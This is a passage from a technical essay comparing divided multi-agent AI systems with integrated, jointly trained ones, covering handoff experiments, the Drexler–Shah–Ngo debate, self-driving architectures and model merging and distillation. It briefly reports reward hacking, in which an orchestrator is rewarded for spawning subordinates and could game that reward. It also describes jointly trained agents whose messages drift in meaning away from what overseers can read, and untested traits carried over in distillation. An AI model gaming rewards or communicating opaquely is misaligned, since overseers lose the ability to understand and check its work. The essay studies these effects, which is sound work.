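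Anchan and Sen then tested the model on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, set to a low level of reasoning. Some entries cancelled or released earlier entries identified only by number, so the agent needed either its history or a good note. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7 per cent with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71 per cent with more than 36,000. From this curve and a separate test of handoffs, they calculated a crossover at 10 transactions. They ran 100 ledgers at each of three lengths, with a new agent taking over after every five transactions.

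| Transactions | One agent, right final balance | Team, right final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The team won at all three ledger lengths, as predicted, but those lengths are all beyond the predicted crossover, so nobody has yet tested whether one agent wins on shorter ledgers. The handoff tax was also hard to measure, with an estimate of 0.036 and an interval from −0.10 to 0.18. The interval for the crossover ran from 6 to 27 transactions.

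Long contexts harm some skills more than others. In another test, the researchers put irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. With 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the same model got 6.0 per cent of the problems wrong, compared with 5.5 per cent without it. But it left out the required answer line in 25.5 per cent of replies, up from none. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix that with less compute than adding an agent.

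The attention tax resembles the limited human ability to keep a whole program in mind, which was one of the original reasons for dividing software. But reducing the tax doesn't require different models, or even more than one agent. A single agent could write itself a note every five transactions, clear its context and continue from the note. Anchan and Sen count that as division too. Their results therefore support splitting long work into stages more than they support Drexler's expectation of substantially distinct systems.

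### How finely to divide

In the tests of Santos's tax system, the number of workers changed while the tools, checks and subtasks stayed the same, so the results can be compared directly. Each case had five subtasks, such as finding the country whose tax applies and looking up the rate. With an orchestrator, accuracy was 72.0 per cent with one worker, 83.0 per cent with two or three, and 77.0 per cent with five. A single agent with no orchestrator scored 75.5 per cent.

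Dividing the task changed where mistakes first occurred. The plain single agent most often went wrong first on the country. With five workers, 39 of the 46 wrong answers first went wrong at the last subtask, which needed all the earlier results. The arrangements with two or three workers made the fewest mistakes overall, but there were only 40 cases, so their lead over five workers could be chance.

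In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each agent only one step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position.

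At an error rate of about one in a thousand, a chain of a million single moves would almost certainly fail. The system therefore sampled each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a sample is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, an answer that gets *k* votes ahead is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, that is about one in a billion, so if errors were independent, the system would solve the whole puzzle about 99.9 per cent of the time. The actual run had no mistakes, although errors were not perfectly independent and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded overlong and badly formatted replies, which often came with confused reasoning.

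This voting takes less computation when the steps are small. An agent that makes 1,000 moves at the same error rate gets them all right only 37 per cent of the time, and wrong sequences can differ in many ways, so the system would need many samples, each 1,000 moves long, to find matching ones.

The puzzle is unusually suited to this method. The next agent needs only the position of the disks, so a handoff loses nothing unless an agent copies the position wrongly. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. The gift boxes are harder, because no list of fields is sure to include the reason that will matter later.

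He studies division into levels, where subordinate agents summarise their findings for a lead agent. In 600 records of AI research sessions, when a search returned only one result, the agent referred to it in its next turn 57.1 per cent of the time. He treats this as the share of findings that survive a summary. After also allowing for briefs that go wrong, he estimates that a two-level system keeps 53.6 per cent as many findings as a single agent that reads everything. But some of those results were probably useless and rightly ignored, so the true loss may be much smaller.

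Long contexts are also expensive because the model reprocesses earlier material at every turn. He calculates that two levels start to deliver more findings than one at equal cost once the budget would cover about 403 findings from a single agent. Real sessions with coding agents typically involved 22 to 40 tool results.

A lead agent that reads fewer items is less likely to absorb a false one, a benefit that He calls integrity. Suppose each item has a 2 per cent chance of being false. A lead agent that reads 100 items has a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of avoiding every falsehood. If it reads ten summaries instead, and each has the same 2 per cent chance of being false, that rises to 82 per cent. This assumes that a summary of ten items is no more likely to contain a falsehood than one item is. If subordinates pass false items on, the advantage disappears. He derived the benefit from a formula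 and didn't measure it, and considers the formula too harsh because one false fact needn't ruin a task.

### Extra computation and structure

A team of agents often makes more model calls than a single agent, so it may do better simply because it uses more computation. Santos cites Anthropic's report that a research system with a lead agent and subordinates beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test. The system also used about 15 times as many tokens, so the comparison can't show how well a single agent would have done with that many.

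Santos tried to separate the effect of dividing the task from that of extra computation by giving the plain single agent a longer prompt, with examples and instructions to use scratch notes, until it used nearly as many tokens as the two-worker system. Its accuracy rose by only one point, to 76.5 per cent, 6.5 points below the two-worker system. The interval for that difference ran from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 points ahead, so extra computation could still explain the two-worker system's advantage.

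In one fault test, the researcher forced a timeout in the system with one orchestrated worker. The worker restarted, and accuracy rose from 72.0 to 88.0 per cent, higher than any arrangement achieved in normal operation. It used 21,793 more tokens per case, nearly three times the usual total. The plain single agent did not benefit from a restart in this way, and used slightly fewer tokens. Extra computation may therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how a system uses it.

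The results on the longest ledgers are clearer evidence that structure matters. With 100 transactions, the team and the single agent generated almost the same number of tokens, averaging 10,195 and 10,046. The single agent also read ten times as much as the team, because it processed its growing history at every step, so its failures can't be due to a smaller token budget. On the 20-transaction ledgers, however, the team generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes.

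When agents vote on repeated attempts at the same step, the main limit is shared mistakes. In the simplest version of Anchan and Sen's model, each attempt fails with probability *ε*, and with probability *ρ* all the attempts share one outcome. Adding voters therefore cannot reduce the failure rate below *ρε*. Letting one agent think longer also stops helping at some point. With a large enough budget, the better choice is the one that can reach the lower failure rate, so a team of copies that make the same mistakes may be worse than one agent with more time.

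### Better models and larger teams

Better models could make division less useful or more useful, depending on what improves. In the 40-step example, suppose a new model halves the failure rate at every step, to 0.5 per cent for early steps and 1.5 per cent for later ones. One agent now succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and four agents about 70 per cent, so the team's lead falls from 21 percentage points to 10. Handoffs must now work at least about 90 per cent of the time to be worthwhile. If the new model also halves the failure rate of handoffs, the team succeeds 76 per cent of the time. If the model instead stops getting worse as its context fills, one agent does better on tasks of any length.

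The crossover point moves as models improve, and people also tend to give better models longer tasks. With the improved steps and the old 95 per cent handoffs, one agent completes an 80-step task 33 per cent of the time, while eight agents with ten steps each complete it 47 per cent of the time.

Experimental results are mixed too. The 45 per cent threshold suggests that teams lose their advantage as single agents improve, and Tran and Kiela found that the sequential team had no lead with newer versions of Gemini. But a 2026 study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, as Anchan and Sen report it, found that a much stronger model gained more from dividing the task. The task mixed investors' transactions into long price tables. When experts divided the work by investor and used ordinary code to coordinate the agents, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, and the cost rose from $478 to $555. GPT-4o's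 score rose only from 22.1 to 22.6, since a fresh context doesn't help a model that fails at the individual steps. Systems that designed their own teams gained at most 6.6 points, so much of GPT-5's improvement depended on people knowing where to divide the task.

None of these experiments involved a very large team. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents and warned that beyond three or four, each agent has too few tokens left to reason with. This limit follows from their fixed budget of 4,800 tokens, which would give 10,000 agents less than half a token each.

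OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, the agents took 88 hours to find the solution that the company published in September 2026. If all 10,000 ran the whole time, one agent would have needed about 100 years to do the same work. The result shows that a very large team of agents can solve an extremely hard problem, and that dividing work can save a lot of time even if it saves no computation.

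This case doesn't show how much the team's organisation contributed. To find out, someone would have to give the same amount of computation to 10,000 agents working independently, and to a smaller team running for longer. It also matters where the main idea came from, because a team that starts with a method is closer to the agents in the Towers of Hanoi, which already had a strategy. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

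Mathematics also suits large teams better than most work does. A computer can check a formal proof, so a failed attempt wastes computation but needn't corrupt the result, and the next agent can see from a formally stated lemma exactly what it may rely on. An agent choosing a supplier of gift boxes has neither advantage. Even a team of 10,000 agents can run on one model, so its size isn't evidence that advanced AI will consist of specialised models.

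## Training components together

Most of the agent teams described so far combine models that have already been trained. If an agent leaves the reason for rejecting a supplier out of its note and this causes a problem later, the agent doesn't learn from the mistake. A developer can instead train the components together, so that a mistake in the final result changes both the component that wrote a message and the one that read it. The components may then work together much better, but they may also stop working with any other components.

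### How an error crosses a boundary

In this example, two components have one weight each. The sender multiplies its input by 2, and the receiver multiplies the sender's message by 3. An input of 1 gives a message of 2 and an output of 6. If the right output is 10, the output is 4 too low.

The training program calculates how sensitive the output is to a small change in each weight. The output rises by 2 for each unit added to the receiver's weight, because the message is 2. It rises by 3 for each unit added to the sender's weight, because the receiver triples the message. If the program moves each weight by 0.05 × the error × that weight's sensitivity, the receiver's weight goes from 3 to 3.4 and the sender's from 2 to 2.6. The output is now 8.84, and two more steps bring it to 10.00.

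Real networks use the same rule with many more weights. If *w* is a weight in the sender, *m* the message, *y* the output and *E* the error, then

∂*E*/∂*w* = ∂*E*/∂*y* × ∂*y*/∂*m* × ∂*m*/∂*w*,

where ∂*E*/∂*w* means the change in *E* for each small change in *w*. The middle factor depends on the receiver's weights. The sender's training therefore uses the very details that Parnas wanted a module to hide.

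Backpropagation across components requires them to exchange numbers that can change gradually. If a component sends English text, a tiny change in its weights usually leaves every word the same, so the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Developers of language-model agents mostly use reinforcement learning instead. They run the agents on a task many times, score the results, and make the choices in the better attempts more likely.

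### How an interface loses its meaning

Suppose the right output is 6. Weights of 2 and 3 produce it, but so do 12 and 0.5, or any other pair whose product is 6. The training program measures only the output, so the pair it reaches depends on the starting weights. If developers retrain the system from weights of 12 and 0.4, small training steps change mainly the receiver and end at almost exactly 12 and 0.5. The old and new systems then give the same output, but their parts can't be swapped.

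| | Old receiver (× 3) | New receiver (× 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Old sender (× 2) | 6 | 1 |
| New sender (× 12) | 36 | 6 |

Either complete system would pass a test, but installing the new receiver with the old sender turns 6 into 1. In a real network, the message may contain thousands of numbers, and retraining can rearrange or blend them as well as rescale them.

Developers can prevent this by giving the message a target of its own. If training also penalises the sender whenever an input of 1 doesn't produce a message of 2, only weights of 2 and 3 satisfy both requirements. But then someone has to know what the message should be, and a fixed message may be less useful to the receiver than one training would have found.

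Software has only distant counterparts to joint training. In whole-program optimisation, a compiler merges the code of a program's modules, much like the tool that Parnas wanted. But the compiler has to preserve what the program does, and programmers can still find and change each module in the source code.

Coordinated refactoring, in which programmers change both sides of an interface at once, is a closer match to joint training. If a bookshop's programmers switch every price from pounds to pence, the old checkout stops working with the new pricing code, much as the old sender stopped working with the new receiver. But the programmers chose pence and can tell everyone who uses the interface, while after joint training nobody may know what the equivalent change was.

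### The 2019 dispute

When Drexler's report came out in 2019, the disagreement about it centred on joint training. Rohin Shah thought services would come first but integrated systems would gradually replace them, because he expected an integrated system to perform better at any particular task given enough computing power, data and model capacity. His main evidence was that computer vision, language processing and robotics had all improved greatly when researchers moved from modular designs to end-to-end training. He also pointed to psychology, where a huge effort to produce explicit theories of people has not matched people's intuitive understanding of one another.

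Richard Ngo made a narrower objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo accepted that advanced AI might be modular, but argued that it would be uncompetitive if humans had to specify, or even understand, each module's role and interface. Ngo reasoned that people don't know how the best cognitive structures work, so training should find better ones than people would specify. Ngo's example was writing the comments, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout. Ngo couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another service that wrote the essay. Ngo added that if a service needn't perform a known task, each lobe of the human brain would count as one. Many services might also need similar faculties, in which case combining them would be more efficient.

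Drexler had answered some of this in the report. End-to-end training needs inputs, outputs and a measure of success, and Drexler asked what those could be for a system meant to hold conversations, drive vehicles and do AI research. Networks struggled to transfer skills even between similar games, so Drexler saw little reason to expect an advantage from learning radically different tasks in one system. Drexler also argued that narrow training misses useful knowledge. Children often chase balls on playgrounds but rarely into the road, so a system trained only on roads may not model this behavior well. A component trained on a wider range of human behavior could supply that knowledge to the driving system and others.

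Drexler's components need not be as separate as the bookshop's services. He writes in the report that they could be "distinct, yet deeply integrated" in their algorithms and representations. In a later chapter, he describes a possible map on which tasks and services are both lists of numbers, with each task close to the services that suit it. The components that request a service and those that provide it would be trained together so that their numbers matched. In emails to Shah, Drexler went further, allowing services to communicate through opaque vectors and developers to jointly fine-tune systems that often worked together. Shah replied that the more developers integrated the services in this way, the more opaque the whole system would become.

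A commenter called jvmncs asked why anyone had to choose between the two designs. For example, a text classifier, a phone keyboard and a translation program could all use one language service and pass their errors back to it, and the service would adjust its representations to suit all three. Some groups of services would train together in this way and others wouldn't, so designs could range from fully modular to fully integrated. Shah broadly agreed, but again expected the shared representation to become harder for people to interpret.

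Drexler's concessions make the forecast easier to defend but weaken the argument from software history. That argument relied on abstraction, but services that train through one another depend on each other's internal workings. AI could still consist of many such components, but software engineers' experience would no longer give much reason to expect it.

Developers of language models have since found an answer to Drexler's question about what to train a general system on. They train the model to predict the next token, which gives conversation, programming and chemistry the same inputs, outputs and measure of success. There is also some evidence that training on one kind of data can improve performance on a very different kind. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot varied when images were introduced while keeping the total amounts of text and image data fixed.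 Mixing images in from the start gave 43.8 per cent on visual reasoning and 45.5 on text knowledge, compared with 39.0 and 43.1 when they were added only for the last fifth of training. Later, reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised a text-only knowledge score from 84.7 to 86.4. The first experiment did not compare one network with two specialists, and the second result might partly reflect extra training of any kind, but both results fit Shah's and Ngo's expectations better than Drexler's.

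About two years after the exchange, Shah restated the claim in a form that is easier to test. In this version, with enough data, computing power and model capacity, an end-to-end system outperforms a structured one on situations like those in its training, and harder tasks require more of all three. At any given time, structured systems would therefore handle the hardest tasks that AI can do, and end-to-end systems would later take those tasks over. Driving is a good test because it is hard enough that well-funded companies have worked on it for more than 15 years.

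### Driving with written and learned interfaces

Early self-driving cars processed the scene in stages. Perception found the objects, prediction estimated where they would go, and planning chose a path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that a programmer decided what the car should record about each object. For a vehicle, that might be its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on.

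A self-driving car's planner may receive the same description, "pedestrian, not moving", for a person looking at a phone at the kerb and one leaning forward to cross. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) describes this kind of information loss between independently trained stages, as well as errors that travel from one stage to the next. In a 2021 lecture, Adrien Gaidon of the Toyota Research Institute used Conway's law and leaky abstractions to make the same point, and showed a diagram of the stages captioned "The Arrows are Performance Bottlenecks."

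*Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) introduced UniAD, which kept several recognisable tasks, such as detecting objects and mapping the road, but put them in one network that trains as a whole. Tesla went further. According to Understanding AI, it scrapped its old code for an end-to-end design because, as its AI chief Ashok Elluswamy explained, human values were very hard to write as code, even though the modular version was easier to debug. In his written case for the change, which the blog qwagrox reproduces, Elluswamy also calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". In the terms used earlier, this means that nobody could write a good specification for what passes between the stages.

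Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, also moved away from many small models. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo describes the early approach, with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, as "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain at scale. It now prefers fewer, larger models, but has not combined everything into one.

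In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes three large parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar for fast reactions. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. The parts pass information as learned vectors, and during training the error signal passes from the decoder back into the other two.

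Waymo's system also produces lists of objects and road features that people can read. Engineers can test these lists because there is a right answer to whether a cyclist is on the left, just as there was a target for the message in the arithmetic example. The vectors beside the lists have no such target, so training can alter them freely and may change what they mean. A separate layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

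| Design | Parts | What passes between them | Error signal crosses boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early self-driving systems | Perception, prediction, planning | Descriptions chosen by programmers | No |
| Waymo | Two encoders, a decoder and a separate checking layer | Learned vectors, plus readable lists of objects | Yes, among the encoders and decoder |
| Tesla | One network, from cameras to driving commands | Learned numbers within the network | Yes |
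| Wayve | One foundation model, with a "safety expert sub-system" | Learned numbers; few public details about the subsystem | Yes, in the main model |

Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, and that a system with modules can still be trained end to end. So a company's use of the phrase doesn't show whether its AI has modules. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's rivals may play down their own modules because simplicity appeals to investors, and gives Wayve's safety subsystem as an example of such a module.

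The companies disagree about whether to keep the remaining boundaries between components. Waymo built a single-model prototype called EMMA on top of Gemini, but found that it reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing power. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said that "just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Tesla and Wayve expect the simpler end-to-end design to win as models and data grow. In the February 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy presented end-to-end systems as better for robotics generally and described Tesla's camera-based robotaxi service in Austin.

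Waymo has a stronger published safety record than Tesla. Waymo (2026) reports that, over more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026, its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. But we can't tell from this record how much the architecture contributed, because Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, which Tesla does without, and has been developing driverless cars for longer. A fair test would compare two versions of the same car trained on the same data, one of which blocks the error signal at the boundaries between components.

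Some research benchmarks compare a model's path with a human driver's recorded path. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* notes that a model can do well on these by continuing the car's present motion regardless of the road. Joint training can also create conflicts between tasks. If the planning error would raise a shared weight by 3 and the detection error would lower it by 2, the weight rises by 1 and neither task gets the change it needs. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) suggests that such conflicts may limit the performance of existing driving models. It improved one such model, HiP-AD, by dividing the training objectives into two groups and training different weights for each.

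Ngo's objection has held up well in driving. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gives nearly the same reason for using learned vectors: nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for driving well. Human-specified descriptions remain only as a second channel for checking and simulation. Shah's predicted sequence also fits so far, as small hand-arranged models have given way to larger ones trained end to end. It is still unclear whether the last few boundaries will also disappear. A car has fixed computing power and only milliseconds to react, a constraint that Shah's claim sets aside.

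Drexler was right that a driving system benefits from knowledge it couldn't get on the road. Waymo gets that knowledge from Gemini, a general model that also holds conversations, although Drexler thought it implausible that a single system would be the best way to develop both skilled driving and witty conversation. After further training, the driving system and Gemini still run as separate products. This is close to jvmncs's proposal of distinct parts that learn through one another.

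### Agents that learn as a team

Language-model agents usually communicate in text, so developers can't pass an error signal directly through their messages. With reinforcement learning, the team's final answer is scored, but it is hard to tell which agent was responsible for the score. A team can succeed despite one agent's misleading report, or fail after ignoring a good one.

Moonshot avoided the problem by training only one side of its Agent Swarm, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls the most openly documented industrial case. An orchestrator creates up to 100 subordinate agents, and Moonshot trained the orchestrator while keeping the subordinates frozen. Training both would have made learning unstable and left it unclear which side deserved credit for a result. The orchestrator learns to use the subordinates as they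 are, much as a programmer learns to use a library.

Rewarding only the final score still wasn't enough, because an orchestrator could settle into doing everything itself. The Kimi Team therefore added a reward for creating subordinates. That could lead the orchestrator to create many pointless ones, so they added another reward for subtasks that the subordinates finished. They reduced both extra rewards to zero during training. On searches that needed many separate facts, the swarm scored 79.0 per cent on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single agent, and cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. Since training changed only the orchestrator, these results support training it to delegate but aren't evidence for training components jointly.

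*Stronger-MAS* includes a more direct comparison. Two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to find paths on a 10 × 10 grid. One wrote and ran programs, and the other checked the results and gave the final moves.

| Arrangement | Correct paths |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 5.0% |
| Two agents that trained separately, then worked together | 16.0% |
| Two agents that trained together | 96.0% |
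| The same two agents with their roles swapped | 6.0% |

Separate training improved each agent a little, but neither learned to work with the other. Joint training took the team from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. The collapse after the swap shows how far the two had specialised. This swap gave each agent the other's job, so it differs somewhat from the one in the arithmetic example. A closer test of interface drift would train the team twice and pair the program writer from one run with the checker from the other.

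Most results were less dramatic. With a larger model of 8 billion weights, the untrained team already solved 71 per cent of the grids. With the small model, joint training raised the score on one programming test from 19.0 to 24.0 per cent, but on one set of mathematics problems the version with a separate model for each role scored 35.2 per cent, slightly below the untrained team's 35.9. A version with one set of weights for both roles scored 39.6 per cent on the same problems and 96.0 on the grids, where separate models scored 97.0. The gain on the grids therefore came almost entirely from training as a team rather than from having two models, so it is poor evidence that AI will consist of specialists.

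*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the credit problem in a research assistant whose main agent and subordinates also share one set of weights. For each question, the method samples several attempts and calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing its score with the average. If only one of four attempts is right, that attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. Training then makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

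Normally, every subordinate model would receive the team's score. In a version of this training called LEAD-RL, another model sees the correct answer during training and judges each subordinate's report.

| Judgement of the report | Team does better than average | Team does worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Reinforced | Left alone |
| Neutral | Reinforced | Discouraged |
| Harmful | Left alone | Discouraged |

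On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, training only the main agent gave a score of 70.39 per cent, training all the agents with the same credit gave 71.00 per cent, and LEAD-RL gave 73.49 per cent. The first two scores were below the model's score before reinforcement learning, so training all the agents together with the same credit made the system worse. The gap between LEAD-RL and shared credit is about 32 of the test's 1,266 questions. LEAD-RL also needed 24.5 per cent fewer steps along the longest chain of work. The method depends on a judge with the right answers, which is easy to provide for trivia but much harder for tasks such as advice on choosing a supplier.

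Joint training of this kind could change what the agents' English means, just as it can change what a vector means. For example, a subordinate might learn to write "possibly" only when it was nearly certain, and the main agent might learn to read it that way. LEAD-RL penalizes moving far from the original model's way of writing. This should slow such drift, but the penalty does not measure whether an outsider would understand the reports.

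### Tuning prompts jointly

Developers who can't change a model's weights can still adjust several prompts to work better together. The best-known tool for this is DSPy, an open-source framework that began at Stanford University. The developer specifies what each step of a program receives and returns, and how to score the final result. An optimiser then tries different instructions and worked examples for the steps and keeps those that raise the whole program's score. Ten candidate prompts for each of five steps give 100,000 combinations, so the optimiser has to search selectively. One of DSPy's optimisers, MIPRO, uses a statistical model to predict which combinations are worth trying. Another, GEPA, has a language model read records of earlier runs and suggest changes to the prompts.

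The interface between components can also change when their prompts are optimised together. An optimiser might rewrite the prompts so that the bookshop's search agent lists the best match last and the writing agent relies on the final item. Someone who then replaced only the search prompt would break the program. But an engineer can find the dependency by reading the two prompts, which is impossible with two sets of weights, and can undo the change by restoring a text file.

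*JoMoHa* (2026) combines this with ordinary training. One model, the Engineer, writes the harness (the software and instructions around another model, the Solver). Both learn from how well the Solver does.

| What learns | Score |
|---|---|
| Harness only | 80.5% |
| Solver's weights only | 89.5% |
| Both, without special coordination | 88.5% |
| Solver, with new harnesses from an Engineer that doesn't learn | 90.5% |
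| Both, with the full method | 97.0% |

In *JoMoHa*, simple joint training did slightly worse than training the Solver's weights alone. The large gain came only after the researchers added ways of coordinating the two learners. *JoMoHa* also gives a small example of how a component's performance can depend on what it is paired with. Two harnesses both scored 95.0 per cent with an earlier version of the Solver, but with a later version one stayed at 95.0 while the other reached 96.5.

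### Owners, costs and spare parts

Joint training requires someone who can change every component, which is easier to arrange inside one company than between several. If the bookshop's agents use a model that OpenAI owns, the bookshop can't use its errors to update that model's weights. It can only train its own components to work with a fixed model, as Moonshot did when it kept its subordinates fixed. OpenAI may later replace the model, leaving the bookshop's components trained to work with one that is no longer available.

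Even if its owner is willing, a shared service may have users whose needs conflict. In jvmncs's example, the translation program might need the language service to distinguish formal from informal ways of saying "you", while the keyboard needs it to tolerate spelling mistakes. One representation may well serve three users, but the error signals from thousands would often conflict, and every update made for one would oblige the others to test their products again. The owner would probably do better to keep a general model and let each customer train an adapter for it, though this would give up part of what jvmncs hoped to gain.

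Training agents together takes more computation as the team grows. To get eight scored attempts at a question from a main agent with ten subordinates, the developer has to run 88 agents but gets only eight final scores. Training each agent on its own short task gives more frequent feedback for the same computation, if the developer can define good work on that task. The Kimi Team saved some computation by training the main agent with small subordinates first, then larger ones.

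Joint training therefore suits components that one organisation owns, often uses together and expects to replace together. It works against two of the reasons for dividing software, independent change and independent teams, because a team that improves its own component may need the others to be retrained. For example, Waymo could let the group that works on its sensor encoder change the code freely, but a new encoder that produced vectors unlike those the decoder was trained on would need another round of training before it could be used in a car. Joint training interferes less with separate scaling, because the company can still run extra copies of one component after training.

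## Merging, distilling and splitting models after they are built

Developers can train models separately and combine them into one system afterwards, or split a small model off from a large one. If this takes few resources, an early decision about how to divide an AI system matters less than the same decision in software.

Suppose the bookshop wants to join its payment and stock services. Its programmers have to replace the requests between them with function calls, reconcile two databases that may number the same orders differently, and move the records while customers keep buying books. Averaging the weights of two neural networks sometimes produces one network that does both jobs, but programmers can't combine the two services by averaging their source code.

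### Averaging weights

To merge *k* specialists with the model they came from, a developer takes each weight in turn and averages its values:

*θ*(merged) = (*θ*₀ + *θ*₁ + … + *θ*ₖ) / (*k* + 1),

where *θ*₀ stands for the weights of the original model and the others for those of the specialists. This needs no data and no training. The models must have the same architecture, so that their weights line up, and they usually need a common starting point too.

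The two-weight system from the previous section shows why. Weights of 2 and 3 turn an input of 1 into 6, and so do weights of 12 and 0.5. But their averages, 7 and 1.75, turn it into 12.25. If a developer fine-tunes the first system slightly, to 2.2 and 2.73, averaging it with the original gives weights of 2.1 and 2.865, which turn 1 into about 6.02.

More elaborate methods merge the changes that fine-tuning made. Task arithmetic subtracts the original model's weights from each specialist's, scales the differences, and adds them to the original weights. TIES also tries to resolve conflicts where fine-tuning moved the same weight in opposite directions in different specialists. Companies use merging in products. *Command A* (2025), for example, describes a commercial model that combines several kinds of expertise by merging. But *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns of a "see-saw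 effect", in which improving one domain can make another worse.

### Training one model on its specialists

Distillation is slower than merging but usually loses less capability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned one base model into specialists for six fields, including mathematics, programming and agentic search. DeepSeek trained each specialist with a large amount of reinforcement learning, then used it to generate training examples in its field. It then trained a single model on all the examples. Models trained this way scored slightly below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

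In this method, the student practises on text that the specialists wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including mistakes that no specialist would have made. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason for on-policy distillation, which works as follows:

1. The student answers a question.
2. The training program selects the specialist for that subject and computes how likely the specialist would be to choose each possible token at every point in the student's answer.
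3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

The error at each point is the sum, over possible tokens, of *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* is the specialist's. If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the error is 0.51. The error is zero when the student's probabilities match the specialist's.

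In January 2026, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, proposed a version with several teachers, and other developers soon adopted it. NVIDIA added it to its training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used more than ten teachers and dropped its predecessor's stage of mixed reinforcement learning. Solar Open 2 combined twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) combined seven, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combined two. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA distilled four specialists into the Super model but skipped this stage for Lightning.

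Adding specialist teachers does not increase the teachers' total computation if the number of answers stays the same, because each answer goes to only one teacher. Twelve teachers with 250 billion weights each would not fit on Solar's chips together, so the training program kept one on a chip and swapped in the others as needed.

### How much consolidation loses

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compared ways of combining six specialist models that had moved a long way from their common starting model. The specialists covered subjects such as general reasoning, image perception and business tasks that require tools. The table shows each method's average score across the six subjects and how much of the specialists' improvement it kept.

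| Model | Average score | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Average of all the weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES, the best form of weight merging | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier form of on-policy distillation | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
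| Six specialists, each on its own subject | 73.67 | 100% |

The full method starts from the averaged weights, which resemble the specialists more closely than the original model does. It then trains mostly on questions that a specialist answered correctly and the starting model did not, giving each specialist equal influence regardless of answer length. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an extra teacher so that the student keeps its existing abilities. A short second round of training focuses on subjects where the student still lags.

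The percentages make the differences look larger than they are, because the specialists improved on the starting model by only 3.57 points. Simple averaging scored 2.71 points below the specialists. The average score also obscures a decline on business tasks with tools, where plain distillation produced a model that scored 69.26, below the starting model's 72.90. The full method's lead over its best rival was smaller in a second test on an open model, where it kept 97.5 per cent of the improvement and the rival kept 94.1 per cent.

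A common origin matters for distillation too. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that specialists from one base share an architecture and a vocabulary, so developers can merge their weights and compare their probabilities token by token. But a shared vocabulary isn't enough. In *MOPD* (2026), a student scored 51.5 on a mathematics competition with a teacher of the same origin. When the researchers substituted a larger, stronger Qwen3 model of different origin, the score fell to 45.6. They also tried another version of the training objective, which had worked about as well for teachers of the same origin, but with the Qwen3 teacher training collapsed and the student scored 0.9.

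The same condition made the preference for owls pass from teacher to student, so consolidation may also carry over traits that nobody tested for.

### Keeping specialists inside one network

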